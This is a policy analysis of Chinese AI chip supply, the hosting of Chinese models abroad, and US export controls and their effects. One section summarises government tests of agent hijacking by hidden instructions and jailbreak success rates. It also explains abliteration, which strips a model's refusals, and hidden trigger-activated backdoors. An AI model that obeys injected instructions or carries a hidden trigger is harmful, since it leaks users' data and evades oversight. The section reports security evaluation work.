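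The Egyptian project is small and has little to do with commercial cloud services. 최's *中화웨이, 이집트에 최첨단 AI 칩 2천개 공급 제안* reports that Huawei proposed 1,408 950-series chips for training and another 600 chips, either 950s or older 910Bs, for inference. Its partner was iFlytek, a Chinese company under US sanctions, and the data centres would support military and surveillance work. If all 2,008 chips were 950s, their total TPP would be 16 million, about the same as 1,000 H200s. The project would give Huawei a foreign reference customer but would not add a host that the Indonesian retailer could use.

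There seems to be no confirmed large installation of Chinese AI chips in the Gulf states. The United Arab Emirates relies on American chips. Its two main AI computing companies, G42 and Core42, can buy advanced American chips without a licence until 6 April 2027, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026), and Nvidia supplies nearly all of them. McGuire estimated that the 35,000 Nvidia GB300s that the United States planned to sell to the Emirates in 2025 had half as much processing power as all the AI chips Huawei would make that year.

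ByteDance and Tencent both announced investments in Saudi Arabia at a technology conference in Riyadh, according to *Chinese tech companies plant deeper roots in Saudi Arabia* (Warner, 2026). But these investments need not involve Ascend chips.

Huawei Cloud's own service is further along than any of these projects. Foreign customers have been able to rent clusters of Ascend 950 chips from it since 30 November. But those chips could be in China, so the launch doesn't prove that Huawei has installed large numbers of them abroad.

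### Can a foreign company legally use an Ascend chip?

In May 2025 BIS announced that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls. It soon softened this to a warning about the risks of using the chips, but kept the same legal theory.

American export law covers some products that never enter the United States. BIS can require a licence for a foreign-made chip if its designers used American software or its factory used American equipment. In its guidance, BIS presumes that this is true of advanced Chinese AI chips and names Huawei's 910B, 910C and 910D as examples. TSMC's illicit production for Huawei gives the presumption some factual basis for the first two. A separate rule forbids companies to buy, sell or use an item if they know that someone broke export law in making or supplying it. The published guidance makes it harder for a foreign buyer to claim ignorance.

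Malaysia was considering the 910C. Officials there could argue that SMIC made their chips, but SMIC also uses American equipment, and Huawei would have to show where each die came from. The 950 series came out after the guidance but still isn't safe to buy, because BIS presented the chips it listed as examples, and US officials repeated the warning about Huawei's AI chips when Huawei bid in Egypt.

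Washington would have trouble enforcing the rule inside a government data centre in Cairo. It has much more power over companies that also want American technology, because BIS can fine them, blacklist them or refuse their licence applications. A Malaysian cloud operator that installs 500 Ascends could lose its chance to buy 5,000 Nvidia chips. G42 has even more to lose, because it needs Washington's goodwill when its exemption expires in April.

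The risk is therefore greatest for the commercial operators that Chinese providers would want as partners abroad, and smallest for buyers that never had access to American chips or have already lost it. The guidance adds little risk for Huawei because the company has been under US trade restrictions since 2019.

It is less clear whether a company "uses" an Ascend chip when it pays for output from a model that runs on one. The Indonesian retailer would rarely know which chip produced a reply, but a bank renting dedicated Ascend servers would, and its lawyers might advise against the contract.

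### Home demand or foreign sites?

Xu said Huawei had no plan to expand abroad "in a fully-fledged way", because it could not yet satisfy demand in China. Chinese buyers also pay well and face no significant new American penalties. Abroad, Huawei has to compete with Nvidia's better chips, train local engineers and reassure customers about US law.

The shortage doesn't rule out small exports. Egypt's 2,008 chips would be only 0.2 percent of the million in McGuire's median case for 2026. Huawei may accept lower profits on such deals to gain a foothold, especially if, as The Straits Times reports, it is leading a Beijing-backed campaign to sell Chinese technology abroad.

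Foreign demand for Chinese models is also small compared with demand in China. Chinese users' requests accounted for about 500 trillion tokens a day in September 2026, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). DeepSeek's two most popular models on OpenRouter handled 80.4 trillion tokens in one week in November, or about 11.5 trillion a day. If the two counts are comparable, Chinese providers could take over all of that OpenRouter traffic by processing about 2 percent more tokens than they do now.

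Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have an additional reason for caution because they compete with Huawei in cloud computing, as Brookings points out, and would rather not depend on it for chips. Alibaba could try to equip foreign data centres with its own chips, but it also needs them at home.

The remote-access rule could make the shortage in China worse. iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026) cites an Institute for Progress estimate that about 24 percent of China's computing power would come from data centres abroad by the end of 2026. If Chinese companies lost all of it, they would need almost a third more capacity at home. They will probably lose only part, but any chips they use to replace it can't be used in Kuala Lumpur. Deliveries of H200s would ease the shortage, if Beijing and Nvidia allowed them.

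Supply could be much larger by 2028. Huawei has moved its next chip, the 960DT, forward from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year. On paper, it will match the H200's computing speed and have twice its memory bandwidth. A Tom's Hardware comparison shows it as half as fast as the H200, but the Nvidia figure used there appears to assume a shortcut that skips some of the calculations. Huawei plans to release another chip, the 970, in 2028, with a TPP of about 28,800. Two million of those would equal about 3.6 million H200s, more than five times McGuire's median case for 2026.

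That number depends on SMIC. If it can't make circuits much smaller, Huawei will have to put more silicon into each chip to make it faster, and each wafer will yield fewer chips. Huawei hopes to avoid this by stacking circuits in layers, which it calls LogicFolding, but the technique is unproven at scale. SMIC's wafer capacity and the supply of memory are therefore better guides to what Huawei can supply in 2028 than the 970's specifications.

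Investors seem to expect most of the new chips to stay in China. Morgan Stanley forecasts that Chinese suppliers will have 86 percent of the country's AI chip market by 2030, up from less than half in 2025, according to Reporter.gr's *Το σχέδιο της Huawei να γίνει η «Nvidia της Κίνας»*. Huawei expects the largest models to become about ten times larger by 2030 and the number of tokens to at least double. If both happen, demand for chips will grow, and even a fivefold increase in supply might leave few to spare.

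Until Chinese factories catch up with demand, providers have good reason to keep their chips in China, as DeepSeek is doing. If the 160,000 chips in Inner Mongolia fall as far short of their TPP as the 910C did, they would still match about 60,000 H200s. That could serve more than 400 million people, based on the earlier estimate for customer-service chat. DeepSeek could offer part of this capacity to foreign customers without exporting any chips, but customers who must keep their data outside China could not use it.

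## What changes for foreign users when a Chinese company runs the model?

In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published an order telling civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their computers. The department worries that DeepSeek's servers are in China and that Chinese authorities could access sensitive American data, according to Boston 25 News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems*. The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026) reports that the order also covers other companies' services built with DeepSeek's models. Agencies therefore have to remove a contractor's product even if the contractor runs V4.1-Flash on its own servers in Virginia, so no data goes to China.

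DHS therefore treats a downloaded model and a Chinese company's service alike. Some risks come with the weights, whoever runs them, while others depend on the host. Only the risks that depend on the host give a customer a reason to buy the same model from Google instead of Alibaba Cloud, so they matter most for how much foreign business Chinese providers could gain from extra chips.

### Hijacking, safeguards and bias

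The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which like BIS is part of the US Commerce Department, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones in September 2025. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". That is a reason to check how CAISI designed its tests, though some of its later findings have been favourable to Chinese models.

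One test measured agent hijacking, in which a stranger hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. For example, a shopper complaining to the Indonesian retailer could include an instruction for the assistant to send back other customers' addresses. In CAISI's simulated environment, agents using DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents using leading American models. Some hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware or gave away passwords.

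Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did much better in 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested whether attacks hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents could make the agent carry out four malicious tasks. Testers picked the most effective of 31 public attacks for each combination and then tried it on new cases. None succeeded against GLM-5.2. In a second test, which covered only one malicious task, an automated system kept improving its attacks. GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American ones. The results still suggest that Chinese developers can fix this weakness.

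CAISI also tested jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that a model gives help it would normally refuse. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 malicious requests about hacking, even with the best of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused in ten tasks that called for working attacks on software without an openly malicious purpose, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) judged the safeguards of DeepSeek's V4 Pro brittle after adversarial tests on weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism.

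When CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with American models, it ran GLM-5.2's downloaded weights on its own servers but tested the American models with any additional filters their developers normally use to screen requests. CAISI warns that tests of Z.ai's own service might give different results. A host can add filters to a Chinese model too, so some of the gap in safeguards depends on who runs the model.

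Weak safeguards mostly endanger people other than the cloud customer. Anyone with a model's weights can remove its refusals, for instance by abliteration, which edits out the part of the weights that produces them. Keeping customers off Alibaba Cloud would not prevent this. A retailer using the model faces the smaller risk that a shopper might trick its assistant into writing something harmful under the shop's name.

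Political bias depends heavily on language. In its 2025 comparison, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. It then asked Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking a larger set of political questions in four languages. CAISI reports that the answers agreed, on average, with about 26 percent of party talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. It didn't test Indonesian. The retailer's shoppers will rarely ask about Taiwan, but a publisher of school textbooks in Jakarta would need to run its own test.

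Fine-tuning can improve or worsen a model's political answers and refusals. A retailer that fine-tunes a model on refund conversations may weaken the model's safeguards without noticing, so it should repeat its security tests afterwards. If the retailer uses only retrieval, without fine-tuning, the model can still be biased on subjects the retailer's documents don't cover.

Hidden behaviour would be much harder to find or remove. A developer could train a model to work normally until a certain phrase or date appears, and then write insecure code. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of possible prompts and could easily miss the trigger. In its published findings on these models, CAISI reports no such trigger, but it doesn't describe searching for one either. Fine-tuning might leave the behaviour intact, because nobody would know what to train against.

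Moving the weights to Frankfurt, encrypting the traffic or hiring a local operator changes none of this, because the weights are the same everywhere. But whoever runs the model can limit the damage. If the retailer's assistant can look up only the order of the shopper using it, and can't contact outside servers, a hijacked or secretly altered model can expose little data.

### What could a Chinese host see or be forced to hand over?

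A host ordinarily sees each question, any documents that retrieval adds to it, and the answer. The retailer's exposure to a Chinese host depends on more than the location of the servers:

| Risk from a Chinese host | Data centre outside China | Encryption | Non-Chinese company runs the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff read customers' data | Helps only if staff in China have no access | Helps if the host lacks the key | Chinese provider has no access, but the new host does |
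| Chinese authorities demand data | Makes seizure harder, but they can still press the parent company | Helps if the host lacks the key | Removes most of the risk |
| Host changes the model | No help | No help | Helps if the contract fixes the version |
| Service stops | Avoids some risks and adds others | No help | Helps if the weights are open |

Chinese law gives the authorities considerable power over providers. Global Voices' *Alibaba sues Pentagon to denounce being classified as a Chinese military affiliate* (2026) explains that the 2017 Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to monitor and delete prohibited content, keep logs and report incidents to the government. It is less clear how far those duties apply to a data centre in Frankfurt. Chinese companies must also assist military and security organisations, according to CNAS.

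China's commerce ministry said in response to the DeepSeek order that Chinese AI companies obey the laws of the countries where they operate, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). That may usually be true. But if Beijing ordered Alibaba to hand over a German customer's messages and EU law forbade it, Alibaba would have to break either Chinese or EU law, and its headquarters, most of its senior managers and its largest market are in China.

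DHS is reportedly concerned about what Chinese authorities could do, rather than about a known case. Sharma similarly notes that nobody has publicly confirmed that China used a hidden entry point in Huawei's telecom equipment for espionage. The lack of public cases is only weak reassurance, because a company that received a secret demand would probably not be free to disclose it.

A data centre outside China protects data best if the people who can log in to it are also outside China. Engineers in Hangzhou who administer machines in Frankfurt may be able to read or copy the data remotely. A customer with sensitive data should therefore ask where the support staff work and who holds the encryption keys, since encrypting stored data gives little protection if the host has the keys. Some newer chips offer confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory and can shut out the host's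 staff, but the customer has to be able to check that it is switched on.

Local operators vary in how much they control. BytePlus will use Mobily's data centres in Saudi Arabia, but Mobily's ownership of the buildings would not by itself stop BytePlus's staff from reading data. Data is much better protected if a local company downloads the weights, runs the model with its own staff and gives the developer no access. The Chinese provider then loses the sale, because the local company is the host.

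### Changes to the model

Any host, Chinese or American, can replace a model with a newer version, compress it to save memory, or add instructions and filters that the customer never sees. Z.ai, for example, seems to serve a compressed version of GLM-5.2, so CAISI tested that version after checking that compression didn't significantly reduce the model's performance.

Censorship is a concern specific to Chinese hosts. Chinese rules require generative AI to follow the state's "core socialist values", and Alibaba sells filtering software that helps developers in China and abroad comply with Chinese requirements, according to Global Voices. A Chinese host could also apply such filters to foreign customers, either under orders or for convenience, which would add to any bias in the model's weights.

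The retailer can detect some changes by asking the model the same few hundred test questions every week. If the answers get worse and the weights are open, it can move to another host. With a closed model such as Qwen4-Max, it would have to accept Alibaba's changes or switch to a different model.

### How could the service stop?

On 23 November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. Suppliers now need a licence to send Apex anything covered by US export controls, and BIS will normally refuse. Apex obtains computing capacity in Southeast Asia for Alibaba, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Yeni Şafak's *US adds 7 firms, including Alibaba-owned company, to export blacklist*.

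BIS listed Apex together with Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud operator under investigation for suspected chip smuggling, and five Megaspeed affiliates. Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links* reports that Apex had provided millions of dollars in capital to Megaspeed. The Straits Times' *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* reports that one of the affiliates had pledged network equipment to Apex as security in 2024. These ties show a close business relationship, but they would also fit ordinary renting. BIS cited a "significant risk" that Apex was or could become involved in smuggling, but it is unclear what specific findings it relied on. Alibaba says that Apex never diverted restricted chips and that it will contest the listing. Megaspeed also denies wrongdoing.

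The listing doesn't name Alibaba Cloud or forbid the retailer to buy from it. Existing chips can keep running, so the first effects would probably be slower expansion and longer waits at busy hours. An abrupt stop is more likely for chips that Alibaba rents, because operators already serving Chinese companies above the remote-access limit need a licence by 17 February 2027. A customer in Singapore may not know whether its requests run on rented chips.

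Beijing could also interrupt supply. In October it proposed export controls on advanced AI technology, including the weights of some models that have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that the draft exempts open-source technology already in the public domain and foreign customers' online use of restricted models. But installing a covered model in another country would count as an export. Chinese providers could get automatic licences to deploy models on infrastructure they own abroad.

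The draft could favour Alibaba's own data centres, but American rules make it hard to install American chips there. The US government normally refuses licences for advanced chips bound for Chinese-owned data centres abroad, so Alibaba has mostly had to rent them. If the draft becomes law, Alibaba might get automatic permission to run a covered model only in data centres it owns. For a covered closed model, the safest option under Chinese rules would then be to run the service from China, which gives foreign customers' data the least protection.

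### Alleged military links

On 8 June 2026 the US Defense Department added Alibaba to its list of Chinese military companies operating in the United States, according to The Business Times' *Alibaba wins ruling on lobbying ban tied to US blacklisting*. The list imposes no formal sanctions. It restricts Pentagon contracts with listed companies and, from 2027, Pentagon purchases of their products through third parties, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*. The Indonesian retailer could still buy from Alibaba, but a German company that sells software to the Pentagon would have good reason not to build it on Alibaba's services.

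The department says Alibaba contributes to "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of sharing civilian technology with the defence industry. Global Voices describes the evidence, most of it news reports:

- Alibaba formed a joint venture with Norinco, a state-owned arms company. Their company, Qianxun, provides precise positioning using China's Beidou satellites. Alibaba gave up its 50 percent share in 2018, but its executives allegedly still control a large stake.
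- Alibaba built data centres with the state-owned telecoms company China Mobile.
- Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent have senior representatives on a government committee for AI standards.
- Alibaba follows Chinese censorship rules and sells censorship software.

The Norinco venture is the most specific link to the arms industry, although cars and phones also use precise positioning. The committee seats and censorship show that the state influences Alibaba, but not that Alibaba works for the military. None of this shows that Alibaba Cloud passed a foreign customer's data to the Chinese army.

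Alibaba denies any military affiliation and sued to get off the list. It argues that foreign companies in China must obey Chinese rules too, and that an independent board runs Alibaba. On 26 October a federal judge stopped the government from enforcing a related ban on Pentagon business with companies that lobby for Alibaba, but didn't rule on the listing. In January 2025, Tencent called its listing a mistake and said it was not a military company or supplier. It had not gone to court by early October 2026.

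A foreign government may worry about these allegations even if it doubts them. A defence ministry has much more to lose from a leak than a retailer, and American partners may refuse to share information with a ministry that uses Alibaba Cloud.

### Singapore's choice

In late 2025, AI Singapore based a version of SEA-LION, its regional language model, on the weights of Alibaba's Qwen, without having Alibaba host the model. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, Alibaba says this generation of Qwen supports 119 languages, so AI Singapore didn't have to start from a model trained almost entirely on English and Chinese. AI Singapore can also train the model further, check its answers to political questions in Malay or Tamil, and keep the weights permanently.

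In late 2025, open American models were weaker than Chinese ones on at least some tasks. In CAISI's tests, OpenAI's open model solved 42.6 percent of software problems, compared with 56.2 percent for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking and 63.0 percent for OpenAI's closed GPT-5. A government that wanted to hold the weights itself therefore had a good reason to consider Chinese models. Choosing one still meant giving up some capability. In April 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading models.

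Low token prices attract governments as well as companies, but a model with cheap tokens can cost more to use if it needs many more of them. In a 2025 comparison, CAISI found that one American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar results on 13 benchmarks. Prices have changed a great deal since then, so a buyer should compare the current cost of finished tasks.

Using an American host would replace exposure to Chinese law with exposure to American law. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities demand data from American providers, including data stored abroad, although a provider can challenge a demand in court. The US government can also limit the supply of chips, as it planned to do with the AI Diffusion Rule. The Emirati companies' licence exemption expires in April 2027. A government that uses a closed American model through an American cloud can't keep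 a copy if the developer or the cloud provider withdraws it.

The safeguards against Chinese legal demands are weaker than those against American ones, because China's courts are not independent of the Communist Party. This gives a ministry handling medical records a strong reason to prefer an American host to a Chinese one. If the ministry can pay for the chips and engineers, running an open-weight model on its own servers would protect the records from both governments better than using either country's cloud.

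Meinhardt and colleagues think AI Singapore's choice of Qwen may still lead customers across Southeast Asia to Alibaba's cloud, since developers who know the model might try its owner's services first. But the Indonesian retailer could run the Singaporean model with any host it trusts.

Singapore's mix of Chinese and American base models also limits its dependence on Alibaba. The Qwen version has 32 billion parameters, far below the 2 trillion in Beijing's draft, so models of this size would probably remain available even if China restricted its largest ones. If Alibaba stopped publishing models of this size, Singapore could keep its current version and build the next one on an American model.

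## Would tighter chip controls hold Chinese providers back or send customers to them?

NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that when the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the remote-access rule in November 2026, it said it wanted other countries to adopt American technology without letting sensitive technology threaten US national security. These aims can conflict. A Malaysian data centre that buys Nvidia chips might rent them to Alibaba, but if BIS makes the owner check every customer first, the owner might look for chips with fewer conditions.

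Chip controls can change which companies have enough chips to host Chinese models and what Chinese developers can train next, but they cannot recall a model that is already public. On the day the rule took effect, every downloaded copy of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash kept working, and Google and DeepInfra could still sell access to the model.

Controls may also change what developers publish. A company with too few chips to serve foreign users loses little by releasing its model's weights, and it can charge other hosts a fee, as Moonshot does. Tighter controls could therefore increase the use of Chinese models on other companies' chips. But a developer might instead withhold its best model and charge more for its limited capacity.

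### How much do scarce chips limit Chinese companies?

In a piece for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, David Feith supports denying China advanced chips and complains that Washington hasn't done so consistently. He notes that even Nvidia's weaker H20 is useful for running models at scale. A ban on only the newest chips would therefore leave Chinese providers with a good supply of chips for serving customers.

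There is more evidence that controls limit training. Chinese developers used American hardware to train 100 of the 103 models they created in 2024, according to AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025). Much of the newer hardware was outside China. Tan (2026) reports in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud company for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips. Those chips have a combined TPP of about 540 million, 45 times the limit in the remote-access rule.

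In *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, Garcia Herrero (2026) expects China's main loss from the rule to be in AI training. According to figures she cites, Southeast Asia provides two-thirds of the computing power China rents abroad, or about 15 percent of China's total.

Chinese developers have published some of the world's best open models during four years of controls, but they could legally rent Nvidia's best chips for most of that time, so their success is weak evidence that controls don't work. The models they train in 2027 will be a better test if BIS refuses most licences for rented chips. In April 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading models. If the gap then grew mainly for companies that had rented heavily abroad, that would be good evidence that the rule had slowed them.

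Chinese providers would keep some foreign customers even if they fell further behind. The Indonesian retailer needs a cheap model that can apply its refund rules correctly, and a model from last year may do that well enough. A company that uses AI agents to write software has more reason to switch when a better model comes out.

Controls also help Chinese chipmakers. Haishi Li, an economist interviewed in *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026), expects the rule to slow innovation at Chinese AI companies while leaving the whole Chinese market to domestic chipmakers. *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Sun, 2026) argues that tighter controls strengthen the incentives behind China's AI effort. Supporters of controls can accept much of this and still prefer them, because extra orders don't immediately give Huawei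 more memory or better factories. The effect could be larger after 2028 if those orders have paid for better chips by then.

### Does selling chips keep China on American technology?

Nvidia argues that if it doesn't sell chips to China, China will build a rival to American technology and offer it to everyone else. Jensen Huang, as chief executive, told American lawmakers, "If we step back, others will step in," according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns U.S. AI hardware export rules could backfire*.

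The argument depends on CUDA, software that Nvidia has improved for nearly two decades and whose libraries save engineers a great deal of work. Once a company has written its programs for CUDA and hired people who know it, buying more Nvidia chips is easier than changing to Huawei's. Huawei then has fewer customers and less money to develop its chips, and is slower to offer a good alternative in places like Malaysia.

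Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won’t Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* compares chips to generators. A generator's maker can't control what the buyer powers with it, and the buyer can replace it later. Anthropic first trained its Claude models on Nvidia chips but has moved most of its work to chips from Amazon and Google. Google's AI laboratory made a similar move to Google's chips.

These examples show that a company can leave Nvidia, but Anthropic and Google had good American alternatives. DeepSeek would have to move its training to weaker Chinese chips with less mature software. Paul Triolo, an analyst who is generally optimistic about Chinese chips, told Pak that Chinese developers still say they prefer Nvidia. CUDA probably does make them slower to switch.

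But Chinese developers don't make this decision alone. Crouse (2025), in *Huang ‘Disappointed’ as Chinese Government Restricts Use of Nvidia AI Chips*, reports that in September 2025 China's internet regulator barred ByteDance and some other large companies from buying the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* points out that China already depends on American chips, which is why people smuggle them, and still spends heavily on its own. The dependence hasn't stopped the investment, which is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's argument.

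Nvidia would have a better case if Chinese companies cancelled orders for Huawei's chips whenever they could get H200s. That probably didn't happen often in 2026, because Huawei couldn't make enough chips for its Chinese customers. Triolo thinks Chinese supply could start to catch up in 2027. Nvidia's sales might then take orders away from Huawei, but Beijing would also have less need to allow those sales.

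Even if selling chips to China kept it on American technology, it wouldn't protect American cloud companies. Alibaba could buy Nvidia chips and use them to run Qwen for the Indonesian retailer, which might otherwise have been a customer of Amazon or Google.

Huang personally lobbied President Trump to loosen the limits on sales to China, according to NPR. He resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, the blacklisted Singaporean cloud operator. GZERO Media expects the scandal to strengthen supporters of controls in both parties. The scandal does not affect whether Chinese developers stay with Nvidia because of CUDA.

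### Where would customers turned away by American clouds go?

Charles Mok, a former Hong Kong legislator, argued in The Diplomat in July 2026 that broad restrictions could push legitimate customers in third countries off American infrastructure and towards Chinese companies, according to Gear Live's *The US Is Reportedly Drafting a Rule to Stop China Renting* (2026). A cloud company that has to check who owns every customer may turn away any it is unsure about to save trouble, and Alibaba Cloud or Huawei Cloud would welcome them. Tan describes a related risk, that foreign data centres might buy fewer American chips to avoid the cost of these checks.

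How well the argument works depends on who is turned away:

- A Chinese developer such as Moonshot could rent from Alibaba Cloud in China instead of from a Malaysian operator. It would then compete with Alibaba's foreign customers for the same scarce chips.
- A Singaporean start-up with Tencent as its largest investor might be unable to convince an American cloud that Tencent doesn't control it. Alibaba Cloud would have no such worry about a Chinese investor.
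- A Malaysian data centre that can't get a licence for Nvidia chips might consider Huawei's. But Huawei has few to spare, and BIS warns that using them may break US law.
- The Indonesian retailer has no Chinese owner and buys only answers from a model. American clouds would have little reason to turn it away.

Mok's argument is most convincing for the start-up. Alibaba Cloud may have no chips available in Singapore if the start-up wants to rent hundreds for training, but it needs very little capacity if it only wants answers from Qwen. Even the 757 H100s that a Chinese company can rent in one foreign data centre without a licence could handle tens of millions of customer-service conversations a day. The shortage of Chinese chips therefore doesn't rule out small customers moving to Chinese providers.

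The rule could also make it easier for customers to stay with non-Chinese hosts, because chips that Chinese tenants now use may become available to others. Garcia Herrero estimates that 32 percent of the data centre capacity now running in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has Chinese owners or tenants. The share could be as high as 63 percent if every unknown tenant is Chinese. Not all of this capacity has AI chips, and BIS may license some of the existing contracts.

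Operators with idle chips would need new customers quickly. The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom* cites a cost model in which a cluster of B200s bought mostly with debt has to be rented out about 80 percent of the time to cover its monthly costs. Suppose an operator has 1,000 such chips and rents out 950, of which Alibaba uses 400. If Alibaba leaves, 550 are still rented, and the operator has to find customers for another 250 to break even. It would probably cut its prices, so an Indonesian company that wants to host Qwen could rent chips for less.

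But non-American operators in these countries now need a licence for new chips. The brokerage CGS International expects American cloud companies to benefit, according to The Business Times' *‘Chilling effect’: US chip curbs could slow Asean data centre growth*. Digital Realty, which is choosing tenants for a new data centre in Singapore, may favour companies that can import chips more easily. The site will mostly run inference and other heavy computing, so the choice of tenants could affect who hosts models for customers in the region.

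These forecasts suggest that American clouds will gain more customers than Chinese clouds, but analysts made them within days of the rule. Garcia Herrero recommends watching chip rental prices, cancelled leases and whether American companies take over the space that Chinese tenants leave. Testing Mok's claim would also require data on where non-Chinese customers went after an operator turned them away, but there seem to be no published figures on this.

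His argument may become stronger with time. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had a similar problem. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* infers that the Biden administration wanted other countries to depend on American AI infrastructure before China could make enough chips to offer an alternative. Nvidia's Ned Finkle objected that the rule would push the world towards other technologies, as HotHardware's *NVIDIA Is Furious Over Biden Admin's Sweeping Tech Export Restrictions* reports. The government never enforced the rule, so neither view was tested.

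The new rule could annoy the region's governments even if they don't switch to Chinese chips now. Tan warns that it could cost them revenue and extend American authority over infrastructure in their countries. He also cites a forecast that the market for shared data centres will grow 42 percent faster in Southeast Asia than in the rest of the world over the next five to seven years. If Huawei has chips to spare in 2028, a government that resents American conditions could buy them for its next data centre.

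David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote in 2025 that China was already exporting Huawei chips with DeepSeek's models to developing countries. AI Frontiers replied that Huawei wasn't yet exporting AI chips and couldn't meet demand at home. Huawei now exports small volumes, but the shortage at home remains.

### What if American chips run Chinese models?

Selling American chips to countries other than China can also spread Chinese models. AI Frontiers argues that many companies and governments want to run open models for privacy or to adapt them, and that most of the strongest open models are Chinese. A data centre in Jakarta may therefore use new Nvidia chips to run Qwen.

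Some officials compare AI exports with 5G, the mobile network technology that Huawei sold to many countries. AI Frontiers finds the comparison misleading because a country that buys Huawei's 5G equipment also has to use Huawei's software, while a buyer of Nvidia chips can run any model.

Dean Ball, the main author of Trump's executive order on promoting AI exports, acknowledged in November 2025 that the United States could build data centres abroad, even with taxpayers' money, and then find that they ran models from China or elsewhere. He suggested that American model developers work with chip companies and data centre operators to build the infrastructure and run the AI services on it, with government support. He pointed to OpenAI for Countries, a programme in which OpenAI plans data centres abroad and versions of ChatGPT adapted to local needs.

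The order led to the American AI Exports Program, through which groups of companies apply to sell a "full-stack" package that includes chips, data storage, models, security and applications. The programme excludes Chinese companies and technologies, according to Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026). Approved groups get faster export licence reviews and priority access to federal credit, as Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches Call for Proposals for American AI Exports Program* explains. The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) reported 78 applications in July, which the government still had to review.

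These benefits would matter most to governments that want to buy a whole data centre. Egypt's, for example, received a bid from Huawei and then an American counter-offer. Federal credit might let an American group match Chinese financing. It would make little difference to the Indonesian retailer, because some American hosts already match or beat Chinese prices for V4.1-Flash without a subsidy.

Whether the programme solves Ball's problem depends on who controls the chips afterwards. If OpenAI runs the data centre and sells access to ChatGPT, it can decide what else runs there. If a ministry owns the machines, it could use the American model for a year and then download Qwen. A contract could forbid that, but a ministry that wants to choose its own models might then reject the package.

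Ball's concern also differs from the American executives' fear that Chinese clouds will take their customers. When an Indonesian host runs Qwen on Nvidia chips, a Chinese model gains a user, but Alibaba Cloud may lose a sale. Supplying more American chips to non-Chinese hosts could therefore increase the use of Chinese models and reduce Chinese clouds' business.

American companies could compete more directly by publishing better open models. Someone who wants a copy of the weights can't replace Qwen with a closed model such as GPT-5. In CAISI's tests in late 2025, OpenAI's open model was clearly worse at software problems than Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. If an American open model had been better, AI Singapore and many private hosts would have had less reason to choose a Chinese one.

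The Carnegie Endowment's *The Other AI Race* (2025) gives another reason to compete over models as well as cloud services. It warns that small design choices could lead a model to describe China favourably and the United States unfavourably, whoever hosts it. Schools could avoid this by using an American model, if they found its own biases acceptable.

Publishing strong American models has drawbacks. AI Frontiers warns that an adversary with enough chips could retrain them to remove their safeguards, which might be easier than training a powerful model from scratch. The developers would also lose some income from selling access. And Alibaba Cloud could host the models for foreign customers if their licences allowed it.

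### Comparing the policies

The table gives the likely direction of each policy's effects. The effects on future models assume that Chinese developers keep publishing their weights.

| Policy | Chinese training | Chinese hosting abroad | Chinese models run by other hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny chips to China | Slower, unless smuggled, rented or Chinese chips fill the gap | Less capacity to serve foreign users from China | Published models unaffected; later ones may be weaker |
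| Sell chips only for use in China | Faster | More capacity to serve foreign users from China; some older chips may become free | Later models may be better |
| License rented chips | Slower for companies that rent abroad | Large services become harder to run; small ones remain possible | Other hosts may gain customers and vacant chips |
| Subsidise American hosting | Little direct effect | Fewer customers, mainly governments | Less use if the hosts offer only American models |
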